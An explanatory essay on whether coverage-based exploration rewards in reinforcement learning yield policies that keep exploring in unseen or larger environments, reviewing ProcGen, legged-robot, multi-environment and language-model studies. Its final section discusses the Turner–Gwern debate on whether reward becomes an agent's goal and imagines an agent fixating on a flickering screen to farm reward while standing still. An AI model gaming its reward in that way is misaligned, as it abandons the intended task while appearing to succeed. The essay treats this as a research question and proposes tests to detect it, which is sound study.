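Suppose a robot walks up and down a hallway of ten cells. Turning round takes one step, so it spends equal time in every cell. It can sense its cell number, its heading and any wall directly ahead. One policy turns round at cells 1 and 10, and another turns round whenever the robot faces a wall. Both reach the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats, so the training score can't be used to tell the fixed routine from the more general rule. If someone then removes the wall at cell 10 and adds ten more cells, the robot that turns at cell 10 never enters them, while the one that turns at walls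 covers all 20 cells and reaches 3.00 nats.

The same doubt applies to tests in a familiar environment. Pratticò and colleagues could rerun the final policy from their method, ROVER, to cover the same maze with about a tenth of the samples that pretraining had needed. Either a memorised route or a general habit of exploring could produce this result.

What an agent can do in unfamiliar states depends on its memory and on whether it is still learning:

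- **Frozen policy without memory.** A lookup table has no entry for a new state. A neural network still chooses an action, based on how the state resembles familiar ones, but it can't tell whether the agent has been there before.
- **Frozen policy with memory.** The agent can record where it has been during the episode and head for places it has missed. It can also use its memory to recognise a training maze and repeat a known route.
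- **Policy still learning from the coverage reward.** Training can reinforce a discovery once the agent has made it. If the robot that turns at cell 10 walks on by chance in 1 percent of laps, it needs about 2,000 steps to discover the eleventh cell. If it never walks on by chance, the reward can't help.

### Unseen levels of the same game

The most direct evidence about frozen policies comes from Zisselman and colleagues, who used ProcGen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. They trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones, with no further learning. The coverage reward was the logarithm of the distance from the current image to its second-nearest neighbour among earlier images in the same episode. The agents had a GRU, a type of recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next.

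They measured the generalisation gap, which is the percentage by which the score falls between training levels and unseen ones. With 200 training levels, the gaps were:

| Game | Coverage reward (percent) | Task reward (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7 | 38.8 |
| Jumper | 8.5 | 27.5 |
| Miner | 4.3 | 13.1 |

The coverage agents had the smaller gap in all of the 16 games except Ninja. The 1.7 percent figure may be too favourable, because an appendix gives 7.7 percent for Maze with the same choice of neighbour and 12.7 to 19.7 percent with other choices. The two rewards also measure failure differently. An agent that covers 90 percent of a maze loses little of its coverage score, but it gets no task reward if the goal is in the part it missed. Even so, all the coverage gaps are well below 38.8 percent.

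In Maze, the coverage agent earned over 90 percent of the score of a hand-written wall-following routine, and it covered the whole reachable area in 70 percent of mazes. Coverage may transfer so well because a short rule about nearby walls, such as the wall follower's rule of turning right whenever it can, can cover many different mazes, whereas the shortest path to a goal differs from maze to maze. Zisselman and colleagues suggest another reason, that a coverage policy can't overfit to the rewards in its training levels because it contains no information about them. It could still overfit to the walls, and the researchers leave open whether coverage policies are less sensitive to changes in how an environment works.

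The full method, ExpGen, combines the coverage policy with ten policies trained on the task. If enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it follows the coverage policy for a random number of steps to try to reach a place where enough of them do. In Heist, the other game in the table below, the agent must collect keys in a maze.

| Method, unseen levels | Maze success (percent) | Heist success (percent) |
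|---|---|---|
| Trivial policy | 50 | 35 |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm | 56 | 24 |
| LEEP, the best earlier method on these games | 66 | 45 |
| Ten policies, random actions when they disagree | 62 | – |
| ExpGen | 83 | 74 |

These success rates measure task completion, not coverage. The comparison with random actions is the most informative, because it shows that the learned coverage behaviour helped on mazes the agent had never seen. But in BigFish, where the main difficulty is coping with changes in appearance, ExpGen scored 6.0, compared with 18.5 for a method designed to ignore such changes.

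Other exploration rewards may transfer less well. *Explore-Go* (2024) also trained a separate exploration agent on ProcGen, using random network distillation instead of state entropy. The paper speculates that this agent explored poorly and cites earlier findings that methods designed for a single task can fail in computer-generated environments.

### Why memory matters

Mutti and colleagues proved that an agent generally needs memory to cover states within a single run. In ExpGen's experiments, the agent's memory came from a GRU, a type of recurrent network, which was vital in Maze for every number of training levels tested. In Jumper, the GRU helped with 200 training levels but helped less as the number grew. In Miner, it helped only with more than 500.

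Memory makes general exploration possible but does not guarantee it. Agents trained for the task instead overfitted more in Maze and Jumper when a GRU gave them memory. In another test, Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal, so the agent saw only its own position. An agent with memory solved 85 percent of its 128 training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones. It had apparently learned to identify each training maze from its movements and then follow a memorised path.

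*PA-SaR* (2026), a more recent study, also supports the value of memory. It trained simulated search-and-rescue robots with a reward for coverage. On 50 held-out maps, a policy with recurrent memory covered 75 percent of the area, compared with 65 percent for a policy that saw only the last four observations. The recurrent policy completed the task on 50 percent of the maps, and the other policy on 12 percent. The study trained each policy only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

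In *Remember Where You Walk*, Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot on 300,000 simulated maze layouts. They rewarded it for entering rarely visited cells and for overall coverage. The policies used one of five kinds of memory and, depending on the kind, covered an average of 65 to 83 percent of the cells in 70 seconds when tested in 100 unseen 25-cell mazes. Two of the five kinds kept only the ten most recent observations, so long-term memory was not essential for reasonable coverage.

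Memory made more difference to how the robot explored. The new memory design stores information in a grid aligned with the maze, and only it could reconstruct the maze layout with much accuracy. Robots with other designs sometimes circled the same walls. Averaged over all runs, the new design's visits diverged from uniform by only 0.008 nats, equivalent to 24.8 equally visited cells out of 25. A typical single run still missed several cells.

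Magnus and colleagues describe the trained policies as mostly restless, tending to pace from cell to cell. The robot does this without receiving any reward, since its policy no longer changes and the visit counts were available only to a separate network during training. This is good evidence that a drive to move around can outlast the reward that produced it. The tests ended before most runs reached full coverage, so they don't show whether the pacing would continue indefinitely.

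A policy can also learn to use its history without a coverage reward. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) uses demonstrations to train policies to choose actions that add variety to what they have already done. The objective counts only states that the demonstrators reach reasonably often, so it gives the agent no reason to explore far beyond the demonstrated behaviour.

### One policy for several environments

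ExpGen tests whether coverage carries over to unseen levels. *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments* (Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli, 2021) studies the related problem of whether one policy without memory can cover several known environments that require different behaviour.

MEPOL maximises average entropy over all runs, while αMEPOL maximises it over only the worst fraction α of runs. In the main example comparing them, an agent explores four rooms on a slope, which helps it reach the far rooms in 80 percent of episodes and pushes it back in the other 20 percent. MEPOL came close to the best possible coverage on the easy slope but did badly on the hard one. With α = 0.2, αMEPOL explored both slopes about equally well, and its overall average entropy was almost the same as MEPOL's. αMEPOL also did better in the hardest of ten grid environments, and its policies were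 a better starting point for learning tasks there.

These tests used the same environments as training, so they show that a policy can compromise between known environments but not that it can explore a new one. The paper's theory gives some idea of how similar a new environment would have to be. Let D be the largest difference between the policy's state distributions in any two environments, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares. Let σ be the smallest share that any state receives. The policy's entropy then differs between environments by at most

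D²/σ + D · log(1/σ).

D is at most the number of steps times the average difference in transition probabilities. Suppose there are 100 states, each with a share close to 1 percent, and the transitions differ by 0.1 percent on average. Over 400 steps, D could be as large as 0.4, which gives a bound of 17.8 nats. That bound is useless because entropy can't exceed 4.6 nats with 100 states. If the transitions differ by only 0.01 percent, the bound falls to 0.34 nats. If the new environment adds a state the agent could never visit before, σ is zero in the old environment and the formula gives no guarantee.

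### Larger environments

Few experiments have changed the size of the environment, and the results vary widely. *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (2025) tested a policy trained with a reward designed for exploration, and the policy kept exploring on larger maps. It covered 95 percent of the area in about 605 steps on maps of the usual size, and over 90 percent in 1,405 steps on maps 300 percent larger.

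Agents trained for a task did much worse after a larger increase in maze size. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), agents trained on 15 by 15 grids found the goal in over half of 51 by 51 mazes. In 101 by 101 mazes, which have about 45 times the area of the training grids, the best method succeeded only 8 percent of the time. The agents could see only their immediate surroundings, so they had to remember where they had been over a much longer journey. An agent trained for coverage could have the same problem if its memory were too small.

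Further learning doesn't always make an agent explore a larger environment well. In *InfoBot* (2019), agents learned to find a goal in mazes with increasing numbers of rooms. The paper's method learned in two-room mazes which places require a decision, then rewarded the agent for seeking them out. Count-based bonuses worked slightly better than this method with three rooms but failed completely in larger mazes, where the method succeeded 85 percent of the time and a curiosity bonus 54 percent. A reward for new states may therefore be of little use in a large space if the agent doesn't already have useful behaviour to build on.

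### Agents built on language models

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained language models to explore text-based environments, such as a simulated household. For each environment, they listed checkpoints a good explorer should find, including places, objects and ways of using them. The reward was the fraction of checkpoints the model found. This is a coverage reward but not state entropy, because it doesn't depend on how evenly the model divides its visits. Its maximum is 1, and the model would earn nothing for finding a room that isn't on the list.

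Training on tasks alone made exploration worse. When models were asked to explore for up to 100 steps without a task, Qwen3-4B's average coverage fell from 28.5 percent before task training to 18.8 percent afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, covered 89.5 percent without this training. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) likewise found that task training in unfamiliar puzzles made models better at following a single path but did not broaden the range of paths they tried.

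Ye and colleagues then alternated task training with coverage training. When Qwen3-4B could explore before starting a task, it succeeded 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.5 percent after task training alone. The researchers also moved objects, changed the conditions for using them and added distractions. The model with both kinds of training had the highest success rate in these altered households and lost the least performance. This suggests that exploration training helps in unfamiliar surroundings, although the test measured task success rather than coverage. The models were also instructed to explore, so the results don't show that they would do so unprompted.

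*State2State* (2026) trains models to reach states found during earlier exploration. Random exploration found better target states than a strong language model did, apparently because the language model kept to the kinds of activity that people usually design as tasks. Training in one text environment improved performance in another, but the model was rewarded for reaching a chosen state rather than for covering many states.

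### Does the reward become the agent's goal?

An agent trained with a coverage reward may learn to seek new places, to follow a routine such as keeping to the walls, or to pursue the reward itself. AI safety researchers disagree about how often training on a reward makes that reward the agent's goal.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents usually don't pursue reward itself. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and the finished agent need not represent reward or pursue it. Turner's test for whether an agent pursues reward is whether it would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might pursue pizza instead of reward. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy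 directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The case is strongest for agents that plan, because reward directly determines what an agent does if it predicts the reward from each possible course of action and chooses the one with the highest prediction. The question asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms behave this way.

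Turner's argument applies to ExpGen's coverage policy and the four-legged robot, since both were trained with PPO. Both kept exploring without receiving any reward, so the behaviour doesn't depend on continuing reward. But this doesn't show what the agents are pursuing, if anything, because an agent that follows walls, one that seeks new places and one that tries to maximise its predicted coverage reward could all behave the same way in an ordinary maze.

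A better test would separate coverage from the reward for it. ExpGen computes its reward from images, so a flickering screen in the maze could produce a high reward while the agent stood still. An agent that had learned to predict and pursue the reward might stay in front of the screen, while one that sought new places would move on. A wall follower would also ignore the screen, unless it confused the agent's vision. Ignoring the screen would prove little unless the agent had enough experience with such screens to know that they affect the reward.

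Another useful test would be to train an agent in a closed space until it covers the space evenly, and then add an opening. None of the experiments above did this. The novelty-search experiment with missing walls used an open maze from the start, and the humanoid that jumped over a wall was still training. C-BET's agents could use keys and doors in unfamiliar environments, but Parisi and colleagues had deliberately rewarded them for causing rare changes, such as picking up a key.

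A frozen agent that went through the opening might only be following a wall. The test would need openings that the agent's usual routine would miss, and comparisons with an agent trained on a task and one that moved at random. Repeating the test with learning switched on would show whether the coverage reward could lead the agent into the new space when its existing behaviour did not.
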